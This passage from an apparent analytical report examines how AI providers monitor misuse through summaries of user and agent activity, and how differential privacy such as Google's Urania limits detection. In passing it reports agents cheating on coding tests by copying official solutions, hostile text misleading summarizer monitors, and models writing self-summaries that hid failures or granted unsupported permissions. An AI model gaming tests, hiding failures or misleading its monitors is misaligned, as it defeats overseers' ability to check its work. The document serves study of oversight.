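4. A reviewer reads the reports that the model has flagged. If the reviewer agrees that a report suggests a violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

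The random sample is a useful check because the model selects citations that illustrate its own conclusion. A reviewer who opened only those citations could conclude from three odd clicks that the user had committed fraud for a month.

The second model can use only the details that the first step preserves. Suppose one account has clicked a sign-up button 400 times on its owner's test site, and another has clicked 400 adverts on strangers' sites. The two reports will look very different if the summaries name the site and the thing clicked, but if each summary reads "clicked a button on a web page", the reports will be identical and the second model cannot tell the accounts apart.

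The method would also miss a click farm that spreads its clicks thinly over hundreds of accounts, unless Clio grouped them.

### How Anthropic checked the summaries

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the original interactions, which came from real use and the company's own simulated attacks. They rated each summary on a four-point scale for accuracy (whether it avoided inventing anything) and for completeness. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the interaction was harmful, including summaries with minor deficiencies.

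These are good results, but they don't show how well the summaries preserve signs of misuse. If 1 in 100 interactions in the sample was harmful, the summarizer could have failed on every harmful one and still scored 98% or more for completeness. The simulated attacks make that unlikely, but Sumers and colleagues don't report the sample size or give separate results for harmful interactions.

Reports on whole accounts are harder to check because they involve more inference. Sumers and colleagues call them "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns" in practice, but give no figure. They also measured precision and recall for the harm levels against human judgements, and used the results to improve the instructions. They didn't publish those results, the share of accounts flagged or the time reviewers saved.

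The checking procedure may also have made recall look better than it was. Reviewers read the report first and opened the originals only if the report looked suspicious, so they would presumably have recorded a harmful account as harmless if its report looked harmless. To find such misses, Anthropic would need to review the originals of some unflagged accounts, which would expose more innocent people's activity to reviewers.

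Reviewers may also be more confident than they should be. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites three user studies in which an interface for finding errors in agents' records raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

Anthropic's system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which its written definitions of harm had not covered. Apart from the work of known testers, the most harmful behaviour it found was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces. Sumers and colleagues don't report finding a click farm or say whether ordinary classifiers missed the explosives or the spam, so it's unclear how much the summaries improved detection. They describe the method as early research with room to improve.

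### An outside test on harmful tasks

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried Anthropic's method in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. They gave agents 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall, in an isolated test environment. Language models monitored the agents and judged whether each task was malicious. Without summaries, the monitors detected 77% of the tasks on average, but most detected over 90% of ordinary harmful requests, such as one for a fake news story.

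Tian and colleagues found that hierarchical summarization improved detection by up to 13%, and helped more when the monitor was a stronger model. They tested it on the actions of one agent, built on Claude 4 Sonnet. Without it, a monitor using the same model had caught 40 of the agent's 52 tasks, so the improvement amounts to about five more tasks, or seven if the 13% means percentage points. They still consider monitoring too unreliable to be the only safeguard.

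The method was meant to reveal patterns across hundreds of interactions, but each task in the test was a single run of at most 15 steps, so the test didn't measure whether the summaries can do this. The team also reports only the share of malicious tasks that the monitors caught, so a monitor that labeled every task malicious would have scored 100%.

The wording of the instructions probably made detection easier too. One asked the agent to copy pictures "stealthily" for "unauthorized exfiltration", which means taking data without permission. A monitor given the instruction and the agent's reasoning flagged the task as malicious, while a monitor given only the copying commands did not. A real thief might ask for a backup instead, and a summary based on that request would record a harmless purpose, so the summary also needs to record where the files went.

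### What gets lost in the first summary

Leaving out details can help a reviewer. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) summarize each action of an agent in about 20 words, covering what it did and why. Their software then shows the reviewer which kinds of action are unusually common in one group of agents. They tested it on three sets of records in which agents had cheated on programming tests, and counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case.

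| Test | With summaries | Without summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 3 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 8 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 31 |

Without the summaries, the software tended to group actions by the project an agent was working on, which hid similar behaviour across projects. The summaries removed project details, but the reviewer could still click through to the original action. Removing these details should also protect privacy, although that wasn't the team's aim and its test data was public.

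But someone has to decide which details are irrelevant. In the SWE-bench case, agents searched a project's history of changes and copied the official solution instead of working it out. When Zhong and colleagues showed one such search to Claude Opus 4.6, it classified the search as "a routine investigation step". The model identified the problem only after the team gave it a report describing the issue. A summarizer that makes the same mistake might produce "looked through project files", which would give readers no reason to suspect cheating. Zhong and colleagues also warn that misbehaviour in only a few runs may not stand out in their display.

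Isak and Dressman object to judging a session before later ones have appeared. Their objection also applies to the summarizer, because it reads one interaction at a time.

*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters as records get longer. It compared two systems for judging whether an agent's activity was unsafe. MAGE keeps a fixed-size text memory and updates it at every step. The paper's own system, also called TRACE, first reads the whole record and compresses the signs of risk into 16 strings of numbers. A second model then judges the full record, using these as a guide.

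On a benchmark of long conversations, Hong and colleagues lengthened the context in stages to more than 8,000 words. MAGE's score fell from about 78% to 55%, while TRACE's fell only from 79% to 76%. They attribute the difference to MAGE having to choose what to store before it is clear what will matter.

Anthropic's method should work better than MAGE because it writes a new summary for every interaction, so later activity doesn't displace earlier evidence. But it also chooses what to keep before seeing the rest of the activity. Copying TRACE would fix that only if the provider still had the full record when it made the judgement. People also can't read TRACE's strings of numbers, so a reviewer couldn't use them to check an accusation.

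Azarafrooz's test of full logs showed that more raw text doesn't always help. *StepShield* (2026) found a small difference in the same direction. A language model that judged agents step by step scored 0.59 for timely detection when given the five preceding steps, and 0.55 when given all of them.

The summary's coverage also matters. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) compares judgements based only on an agent's final reply with judgements based on everything it did. The two agreed in 71% of cases, and judgements based on the final reply alone missed 22% of the cases in which the agent completed something unsafe. Automatic checks of the agent's actions, combined with a language model's reading, missed only 3%. The standard for comparison came from the full version of the same process, so these figures measure agreement more than accuracy. Anthropic's instruction to record real-world outcomes is sensible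 because an agent's final reply can leave out what it did along the way.

### Misleading the summarizer

A summarizer reads text written by the people it is supposed to catch, and an agent's record may also contain web pages and files written by others. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) found that hostile text in security logs misled a model more easily when it was summarizing than when it was labelling events or recommending a response. Defences reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. They tested one older model on artificial logs, so the effect may differ in size on current systems. Anthropic keeps its exact summarizing instructions secret to make such attacks harder.

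A summary can also make hostile material look harmless without anyone trying to deceive the model. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 200 pairs of simulated discussions among AI agents, with one agent instructed to be hostile in only one discussion of each pair. The summaries of the hostile discussions could pass a standard toxicity classifier but still retained some of the hostility, and agents that read them wrote more toxic replies than agents that read summaries of the neutral discussions.

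Wang and colleagues studied agents' memories rather than misuse monitoring, but their result suggests that running classifiers only on summaries is risky. In their tests, removing hostile text before summarization worked much better than cleaning up the finished summary. Anthropic uses summaries in addition to ordinary classifiers, which can still check the original request.

A provider could save money by monitoring agents through the summaries they already write for themselves when a long task fills their context window, but this would be risky because the agent would be reporting on its own conduct. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), AI readers confirmed that 1.2% to 2.4% of such summaries contained a restriction that nothing in the record supported, and that 0.1% to 1.3% contained an unsupported permission. The true rates could be higher, because the readers checked only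 summaries that simple rules had already flagged. The paper also cites an OpenAI report that models in training wrote summaries containing instructions to hide failures.

### A summary of an account is a profile

Anthropic's method greatly reduces how much raw text its staff have to read. A reviewer can dismiss a report of harmless activity without opening a single screenshot. This protects the privacy of the account holder and of other people whose information appears on the screen, such as a colleague whose email was open.

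But the report may reveal more about the account holder than any of the originals. In the earlier example, someone had to connect three sessions to infer that a woman was ill. A report on her account could put all three in the same paragraph, because Anthropic asks for a breakdown of all types of use, including harmless ones.

Other software already uses summaries for profiling. *SafeSpeech* (2025) describes a tool for studying abusive language. The tool combines summaries of a person's conversations to analyse their character.

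Anthropic could ask the model to describe only suspicious activity, but this would make detection worse. A reviewer needs to know whether an account belongs to a software tester, for example, before deciding what its clicks mean, and a model can't notice unexpected kinds of harm if it ignores everything outside a list of known ones. A better compromise might be to have the model write a full report, let software read it, and show reviewers the harmless parts only when they affect the decision.

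Sumers and colleagues treat the summaries as sensitive. The summaries have the same access rules as the original prompts and responses, and only Anthropic's Safeguards team uses the system. Clio tells its summarizer to leave out names and private details, but Sumers and colleagues don't mention a similar instruction or say how long Anthropic keeps the summaries.

### Choosing what to keep

A provider has to keep the original data until the model has written the first summary. That could be a very short time, because the provider could summarize each interaction as soon as Claude has finished responding. Producing the account report requires only the summaries. Reviewers need the originals for longer, because they can't check a citation if the interaction it points to has been deleted.

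An invented example shows how much data a provider would hold under three retention rules. The provider has 10,000 accounts, each with 300 interactions a month, and flags 100 of the accounts. Interactions average 50,000 tokens, and their summaries average 300.

| What the provider keeps for the month | Tokens stored | Accounts affected | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | About 151 billion | 10,000 | Nothing, for that month |
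| First-level summaries only | 900 million | 10,000 | Check a summary against the original, or recover a detail it left out |
| Originals and summaries of flagged accounts only | About 1.5 billion | 100 | Re-examine an account that the model wrongly cleared |

Keeping both the original interactions and their summaries gives the best detection, because if Anthropic learns of a new kind of fraud, it can write better instructions and summarize the old interactions again. But it is also the worst for privacy, because a thief would get the originals and a guide to what is in them.

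Keeping only the summaries removes over 99% of the text. This protects well against some of the harm a thief could do, because a short summary of a task need not include a password or a page of source code. It protects much less against profiling, since each account would still have 90,000 tokens of summaries, roughly the length of a novel, describing what its users did that month.

Keeping only flagged accounts' data stores more text than keeping only summaries, but leaves no monitoring record of the other 9,900 accounts once the provider has deleted their data. For most customers, this is clearly the best of the three options. The provider could catch the click farm if enough clicks occurred before it wrote the report. It would be less likely to catch someone who spread an attack over several months, because each report might look harmless and the provider would delete the evidence each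 time.

Keeping first-level summaries for a few more months would help detect slow attacks, but it would also create a longer profile of every customer. That is hard to justify without evidence that the summaries preserve the relevant details. Anthropic could test this on accounts it has already banned by checking how often a model reading the old summaries reaches the same decision as the reviewers who read the originals.

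## Differentially private usage summaries: Google's Urania

Clio's privacy protections rely largely on language models leaving out private details. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* argues that such protections may stop working as models change. Six months after Anthropic's researchers described differential privacy as difficult to apply to written descriptions, researchers at Google found a way to do so. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that groups conversations and describes each group, as Clio does. Its differential privacy guarantee holds even if the model writing the descriptions does not work as intended. However, the descriptions are vaguer than Clio's, and the guarantee covers a single conversation rather than everything a person has written.

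### Differential privacy

Suppose a provider reports that exactly 40 conversations last month were about a rare disease. An attacker who wrote 39 of them can learn that somebody else asked about the disease once. Requiring a minimum group size doesn't prevent this, but adding random noise to the count does.

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result. An analysis M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one added or removed record, and for any set of results E,

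Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

One record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means more privacy. The allowance covers rare results that would otherwise exceed the limit, and researchers usually set it at one in 100,000 or less.

To publish the count with ε = 1 and no δ, the provider can add a random whole number k, which it draws with probability

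P(k) = (1 − e^(−ε)) / (1 + e^(−ε)) × e^(−ε|k|).

Urania adds this kind of noise to its counts. With ε = 1, the noise is zero 46% of the time and at most 2 in either direction 93% of the time. The table shows how likely the provider is to publish certain numbers with and without the fortieth conversation.

| Published number | If the true count is 40 | If the true count is 39 |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 6.3% | 17.0% |
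| 39 | 17.0% | 46.2% |
| 40 | 46.2% | 17.0% |
| 41 | 17.0% | 6.3% |

The two probabilities in each row differ by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The number 40 is therefore only weak evidence that the fortieth conversation exists. Seeing it can raise an attacker's estimate that the conversation exists from 50% to at most 73%, or from 10% to at most 23%.

That limit applies when ε = 1. With ε = 0.1, an attacker's 50% suspicion could rise only to about 52.5%, but with ε = 5 it could rise to 99.3%. These limits hold even if the attacker wrote every other conversation, so planting conversations, which defeated Clio's size threshold, doesn't defeat this guarantee.

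The noise doesn't grow with the count, so an error of 2 matters when the true number is 4 but not when it is 40,000. If the provider publishes several results from the same conversations, their values of ε add up.

### From conversations to keywords to summaries

Urania first needs a list of about 200 keywords, and Liu and colleagues tried several ways of making one. In one version, a model suggests three to five keywords for each conversation. Software then counts the conversations that share each keyword, adds noise to the count, and keeps the keyword only if the result is high enough. A name that appears in only one conversation is very unlikely to make the list. They also built a list from public conversations, which reveals nothing about the private ones but may miss topics that appear only in them.

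Urania then works in five steps.

1. A model summarizes each conversation in a sentence, and an embedding model turns the sentence into a string of numbers.
2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the centres of the clusters. Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never releases the assignments.
3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops the clusters that fall below a threshold.
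4. A model reads the summaries of a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords from the list for each. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones.
5. Another model sees only those keywords and writes a name and a two-sentence description.

The limit of five keywords controls how much noise Urania must add. One conversation can change five counts, so Urania has to divide this step's ε by five to set the noise for each count. If the step has ε = 5, each count gets the same noise as in the disease example, with an average error of about 0.9. With ε = 1, the average error is about 5, which could easily change which keywords rank highest in a small sample.

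### Why the last model needs no trust

Nobody has to trust the model that writes the descriptions, because it receives nothing private. Suppose the earlier steps produce a keyword list K from the conversations x, and the model then writes a text t. The probability of that text is

P(t | x) = Σ P(K | x) × P(t | K),

summed over all possible keyword lists. Removing one conversation can change P(K | x) by at most a factor of e^ε, leaving δ aside. It can't change P(t | K) at all, because the model sees only the keywords. Every term in the sum therefore changes by at most e^ε, and so does the total. Privacy researchers call this property post-processing.

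The argument holds for any model, including one that ignores its instructions or that an attacker controls. Such a model can write a useless description, but the description can't reveal more about a conversation than the keywords already did.

The models in the earlier steps do read private material, so the provider still has to protect the raw text while they process it. A hidden instruction in a conversation could make one of these models pick misleading keywords, but only for that conversation and only five from the list. Urania therefore doesn't rely on the models to remove names.

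The noise can cause Urania to report a topic that nobody discussed. The private clustering can put a centre in a place with no conversations nearby, and the noise can then push the empty cluster's size over the threshold. Urania gives such a cluster random keywords, which the last model may turn into a plausible description. This helps privacy, because a reader can never be sure that a small cluster is real, but it would be a nuisance for a regulator looking for a new kind of misuse.

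### How much detail survives

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Clio's code isn't public, so they built a simplified version without formal privacy protection for comparison. They ran both systems on the same conversations and measured what share of the topics in the simplified Clio's summaries also appeared in Urania's.

The total ε in the table includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for making the keyword list.

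| Their name for the setting | ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7.8% |
| No privacy | – | – | – | 90.7% |

The results show a severe loss of detail, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 in the first row to 300 at "high privacy". Even that setting allows one conversation to change the probability of a result by up to a factor of 148. In the first row, the limit is a factor of about 24 million, so the guarantee itself provides almost no protection. An attacker might learn much less than these limits allow.

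Between the first two rows, the number of summaries fell by only 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering leaves out entire kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. Someone using Urania for oversight would need to know which kinds are missing, because they are often looking for unusual activity.

A language model that compared the two sets of summaries preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, but it was mostly choosing between poor descriptions. When a model scored the summaries separately from 1 to 5, both sets averaged below 1.4.

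Urania's summaries can lose specific details. In one of the team's examples, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" wasn't on its keyword list. Liu and colleagues think human readers might judge such losses more harshly than the model did.

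Google researchers have since tried to reduce the loss. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) replaces clustering with a list of topics. A model proposes the topics from noisy keyword counts, a second call sorts each document into one, and the system repeats this within each topic. The researchers found that Urania's quality dropped quickly as ε got smaller (they tested 0.1, 1 and 10), and that Calliope's descriptions made it easier to tell which documents belonged to a topic. The test data were mostly short requests, reviews and news articles, so it's less clear how well Calliope handles long conversations.

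Calliope also costs more, at about $175 compared with $40 for Urania on a collection of over a million short requests. It has a problem similar to the empty cluster. If the noise hides every keyword, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge, and the list could look sensible without reflecting anything in the data.

### Attacks on Urania

Liu and colleagues also tested whether Urania's summaries leak anything. They made up 100 conversations, one of them on a sensitive health topic, and ran both systems 200 times, leaving the sensitive conversation out of half the runs. They then used a simple detector to predict whether it had been included, based on how closely any published summary resembled it.

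The detector had an AUC of 0.53 against Urania with ε = 21 and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The team considers this evidence that Urania protects better, but with 100 runs of each kind, chance alone can easily move an AUC by 0.04, so the difference is too small to show much. The attack also barely worked on the simplified Clio, which was unprotected.

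Annamalai and colleagues provide a harder test, because they used the attack that had extracted diseases from their copy of Clio. They gave Urania a keyword list made up of the possible diseases, which is about the worst choice for privacy. When the attacker thought a summary revealed the target's disease, this is how often they were right, depending on the language models in the pipeline:

| System | Share of confident guesses that were right |
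|---|---|
| Clio | 100% |
| Urania, ε = 50 | 58% to 100% |
| Urania, ε = 25 | 15% to 51% |

The noise helped because it sometimes made a summary name a disease that nobody in the cluster had mentioned, so the attacker couldn't trust a match. This is encouraging because ε = 25 formally guarantees almost no privacy. But a better attack might remove that extra protection, so a provider can't rely on it. Annamalai and colleagues say that real deployments usually use lower values of ε, and that they chose such high ones mainly to compare the results with Clio.

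### Protecting a conversation or a person

Urania's guarantee covers single conversations, but people who use a chatbot regularly have many. Removing one conversation can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing all c of a person's conversations can change it by a factor of up to e^(cε). The guarantee for that person is therefore weaker, with ε multiplied by c and a larger allowance δ.

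With ε = 1 for each conversation, a person with five conversations has the protection of ε = 5. If a patient wrote 30 of the 40 conversations about the rare disease, noise of 1 or 2 would not hide the difference between 40 and 10. The people who rely on a chatbot most, perhaps because they are ill or lonely, get the weakest protection.

Liu and colleagues describe user-level protection, which would cover all of one person's conversations together, as an open problem. Neither Calliope nor SHIP, a related Google system that produces statistical tables, solves it.

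*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) provides it for a narrower task. The analyst chooses a list of topics in advance, without looking at the private data. Software divides each text's weight, which is at most 1, among the topics and adds up the weights for each person. If a person's total exceeds a cap, the software scales it down to the cap. With a cap of 2, the patient's 30 conversations would add at most 2 to the disease total, and the provider could add enough noise to hide a change of that size.

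Razeghi tested the user-level version on Amazon and Yelp reviews, so its performance on chat logs is unknown. Because the topics are fixed, the method can measure known kinds of use but can't discover new ones, and discovering new ones was the main reason for building Clio and Urania.

A provider could also include at most one conversation from each account in a study, which would make Urania's guarantee cover the whole account but discard much of the data from heavy users. Both methods require the provider to link conversations from the same account in order to protect people. Because the limit would apply to each account, someone with three accounts could have three conversations included.

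### Google's provably private insights

Urania protects privacy in the summaries a provider publishes, but the provider still holds the conversations, and its staff, a thief or a court could read them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address the risks of central collection.

Google Research announced a separate system for this problem, "provably private insights", in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, which says that nobody can inspect an individual's data. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe the system as a way to analyse data from many users' devices inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a computer's hardware that keep a program's data secret even from the company operating the machine.

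Inside the sealed area, a language model that Google calls a "Data Expert" reads the unstructured data, and the system adds noise before releasing any totals. *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Google has published the system's architecture as open source. Tandon's USENIX slides explain that outsiders can rebuild the privacy-critical programs from the public code and check that they match the ones running. This is an improvement on a promise about staff behaviour because people outside Google can test the system.

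Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) describe a system in *SHIP* that assigns records to categories and releases the categories that remain common enough after noise is added. Unlike Urania, it doesn't write summaries. They note that this approach can miss rare categories.

Using sealed hardware also requires trusting it. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* presents a design that adds a cryptographic method of combining users' data, so that privacy depends less on any single protection.

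The slides describe the goal as a system in which unaggregated user data is "never visible to humans", which makes the design less useful for detecting misuse. If a total suggests that many people are asking for help with malware, a reviewer can't use this system to read the conversations and check whether the users are criminals or students. The provider would need a separate system with weaker privacy to do that.

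### What an overseer could learn

*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports statistics produced with Urania from 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini in early 2026. The researchers sorted the conversations into about 800 clusters without looking at any images or individual prompts.

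All their statistics have a combined ε of at most 0.04, with δ = 0, so one conversation can change the probability of any result by only about 4%. This limit is far stricter than any setting in the original Urania tests. The large dataset helps because the same amount of noise distorts larger clusters less.

Random sampling helps too. If an analysis includes each conversation with probability q, and outsiders don't know which ones it included, ε falls to

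ln(1 + q × (e^ε − 1)).

With a 1% sample, for example, an analysis with ε = 1.6 would have an effective ε of about 0.04. The team doesn't say what share of Gemini's conversations it sampled. The guarantee still covers only one conversation. For someone with five relevant conversations, ε would be at most 0.2, which could raise a 50% suspicion to no more than 55%.

The results include specific clusters, such as crying with celebrities in convenience stores at night and putting products on white backgrounds. The team could also compare countries, and found that India had the highest share of conversations involving people in the image, at 65.5%.

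These clusters suggest that Urania can reveal kinds of use an analyst wouldn't have thought to look for. The evidence is limited because the team kept only the social-media clusters that matched trends it already knew about from the press and elsewhere. It also dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. Staff couldn't check the labels against the conversations, so Tucker-Ray and colleagues treat the results as showing directions and rankings more than exact values.

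Urania processed only the text of the prompts. If someone uploaded two photos and wrote "make this look like this", the text didn't show what they wanted. An overseer who relied on these statistics to track fake intimate images could therefore miss many of them.

Regular figures on known problems would be the most useful output for a regulator or the public. A provider could report that requests for phishing emails rose from 50,000 in one quarter to 80,000 in the next, and noise of a few conversations wouldn't affect the conclusion. Urania is poorly suited to this because it creates new clusters each time, and they may not match the old ones. Razeghi's method uses fixed topics, which can be compared from one report to the next. It also includes a public check that the written report agrees with the noisy numbers, so a model can't describe a fall as a rise.

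A regulator might want to know which kinds of user ask for which kinds of hacking help. Chen and colleagues argue that cluster descriptions are too coarse for such combinations. SHIP instead releases a table of artificial records that roughly preserves the patterns in the real ones. Anyone can then use the table to answer new questions without further loss of privacy. On questions with definite answers about WildChat conversations, SHIP was on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative.

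These outputs can show whether a problem is growing and let outsiders compare a provider's claims about misuse with evidence other than examples the provider selected. They can't identify the accounts behind a rise in phishing, and the noise may hide small operations.

How much privacy loss accumulates over regular reports depends on whether the guarantee protects a conversation or a person. If a provider publishes a report with ε = 1 every month, and each conversation appears in only one report, the guarantee for a conversation stays at ε = 1. But someone who uses the service all year appears in twelve reports, so their total ε can reach 12 even if each report protects the whole person at ε = 1.

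## Finding a small group while protecting everyone else

Noise that hides one person's activity in a report also hides small groups. Differential privacy limits how reliably any analysis can detect a group of a given size. The limit barely matters for an operation with hundreds of accounts, but it can make a group of four or five almost undetectable. Enforcement is even harder than detection, because a provider has to identify the accounts it bans, and a differentially private output can't do that reliably. One workaround is to guarantee privacy only to people who turn out to be innocent, but the best-known version makes assumptions that fit AI misuse poorly.

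### How the limit follows from the definition

Suppose a provider's analysis is ε-differentially private for each account, so that adding or removing all of one account's activity changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The provider raises an alarm whenever the result meets a fixed condition, such as a noisy count above 20. The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when there is no group, and the detection rate is the probability when there is a group of k coordinated accounts.

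The limit comes from adding those accounts to the records one at a time.

1. Without the group, the probability of an alarm is the false-alarm rate, F.
2. Adding the first account changes the records by one account, so the probability of an alarm is now at most e^ε × F.
3. Adding the second can multiply the probability by e^ε again, which makes it at most e^(2ε) × F.
4. After k accounts there have been k such steps, so

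detection rate ≤ e^(kε) × false-alarm rate.

The argument doesn't depend on how the analysis works or what triggers the alarm, so even a more sophisticated detector is subject to the limit if its only input is the private output.

If the guarantee includes the small allowance δ, each additional account multiplies the total allowance so far by e^ε and adds another δ. This has little effect for small groups. With ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000, the total allowance for five accounts is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

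One standard interpretation of differential privacy is that it limits what any test can detect. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) shows that, for an attacker trying to learn about one person, ε caps the detection rate of every possible test at a given false-alarm rate. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes the same limit as a choice between many false positives and many misses. In misuse detection, the provider is in the attacker's position, so the limit applies to its tests too.

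### How large a group has to be

With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, any analysis detects a single account at most 0.03% of the time and a group of five at most 1.5% of the time. The limit grows by a factor of e with each added account, so it stops mattering at about nine accounts, where it is roughly 81%, and it exceeds 100% at ten.

A simple analysis gets close to this limit. The provider counts the accounts that did something suspicious and adds Laplace noise, which is a continuous version of the noise in the rare-disease example. With a scale of 1, the noise exceeds t with probability ½ × e^(−t). For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the provider must set its alarm at t = ln(5,000), or about 8.5 above the normal count. A group of 8.5 accounts would raise the true count to that level, and the noise would then push the published count over it half the time.

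| Accounts in the group, ε = 1 | Highest possible detection rate | Detection rate of the noisy count | Group size for the same rates, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 10 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 50 |
| 8 | 30% | 30% | 80 |
| 9 | 81% | 69% | 90 |
| 12 | Over 99.99% | 98% | 120 |

For groups of up to eight accounts, the noisy count performs exactly as well as the limit allows. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) compares the noisy count with the limit across all false-alarm rates, for four records and ε = 0.5, and the two curves are almost indistinguishable. The limit is therefore not overcautious, and a practical system would not beat it.

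The last column follows from the formula, which contains k and ε only as a product. Dividing ε by ten multiplies every group size by ten, so the noisy count reaches 50% detection at 85 accounts.

These figures overstate how well the detector works, because they assume the provider knows what the count would be without the group. The number of innocent accounts that ask about a topic such as remote access changes from month to month, so a rise of nine could be ordinary variation.

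If a provider scans 10,000 clusters at this false-alarm rate and none contains a group, it can expect about one false alarm per full scan. The scan uses up each account's ε only once if the clusters are fixed in advance and each account belongs to a single cluster. If an account could appear in five clusters, the provider would have to add five times the noise, and the 50% point would rise to about 43 accounts.

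Accepting more false alarms helps little. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100, the group size that the scan has a 50% chance of detecting falls from 8.5 accounts to 3.9, while the scan produces about 100 false alarms. Frequent scanning also makes small groups harder to detect. If the provider scans daily but wants each account's total ε for a 30-day month to stay at 1, each scan gets ε = 1/30. A group would then need about 256 accounts for a single day's scan to have a 50% chance of detecting it.

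If each of the invented groups from the discussion of Clio formed its own cluster, a noisy count with ε = 1 would almost certainly reveal the fraud ring of 49 accounts, which a cluster threshold of 50 hides. It would detect the four attackers preparing a break-in about 0.5% of the time. It would detect the 12 patients with a rare disease 98% of the time, although nobody could tell from the count whether a particular person was one of them. With ε = 0.1, the fraud ring would show up only about 1.3% of the time. The chance of detection depends on a group's size, not its purpose, so a provider can't choose a noise setting that reveals only the attackers.

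### Accounts and people

The limit depends on what the guarantee covers. Urania protects individual conversations, so k in the formula would be the number of conversations. Five accounts with 20 conversations each would give k = 100, and the limit would hardly restrict detection.

A privacy guarantee for each person would have to hide an attacker's thousand fraudulent accounts as thoroughly as it hides a single account, because they all belong to one person. In practice, a provider can usually guarantee privacy only for each account, because it doesn't know which accounts belong to the same person. Someone who opens many accounts therefore gets less protection than someone with one. This helps the provider catch attackers, but it also reduces protection for people who keep separate accounts for their work and private lives.

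### Why enforcement needs more than a count

Even when a group is large enough to trigger an alarm, the provider can't ban its accounts without knowing which ones they are, and differential privacy also restricts output that identifies accounts.

Suppose the output is a list of accounts to ban, and the list would include Anna's account 1 time in 10,000 if the provider left her records out of the analysis. With ε = 1, including her records can raise that to at most 2.7 times in 10,000, even if she spent the month writing malware. If the same odds applied to every account, a provider with a million innocent accounts would ban about 100 of them and miss more than 99.9% of the guilty accounts.

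The problem remains even when the group is larger. A count may show beyond doubt that a ring of 300 accounts exists, but any private rule that names one member would name that account almost as often if its own records were removed. A decision to ban someone should depend on what that person did, but the privacy guarantee prevents that information from having much effect.

*How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies* (Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya, 2019) proves a similar limit for yes-or-no questions about whether a record is anomalous. If adding or removing one record changes the right answer, a differentially private method must be wrong at least 1/(1 + e^ε) of the time in at least one of the two cases. This minimum error rate is 27% for ε = 1 and 47.5% for ε = 0.1, close to the 50% of a coin toss.

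*Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) calls outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks". It proposes reporting how many outliers there are and which parts of the data contain the most, without identifying any. A provider could use such a report to decide where to look. But if its staff then read the raw logs and ban the people they find, the investigation as a whole is not differentially private, even though the count is, because the bans depend heavily on individual records.

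A provider can also apply the guarantee only to what leaves its own systems. *BinaryShield* (2025) presents a way for AI services to warn one another about malicious prompts. The sender turns a prompt into a string of bits, randomly flips some of them and shares the result as a fingerprint. The recipient then searches its own logs for similar prompts. The random flips limit what the recipient learns about the original prompt, but they don't protect the recipient's own customers, so the search can still identify one of them by name. The conflict also appears here, because the fingerprints become useless for matching as the privacy setting approaches its strictest value.

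### Guaranteeing privacy only to innocent people

In *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search*, Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2016) avoid the conflict by changing who gets the privacy guarantee. They divide a population into "targeted" people, such as terrorists or carriers of a dangerous infection, and "protected" people, who are everyone else. An authority, such as an intelligence agency, already has a network showing who is in contact with whom. The authority wants a list of the targeted people, but it must keep the protected people's contacts private from anyone who sees the list or its consequences.

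At the start, the authority has identified only one or a few targets. It can check whether anyone else is a target, for example through surveillance or a medical test, but its budget limits the number of checks. It uses the network to help choose whom to check first.

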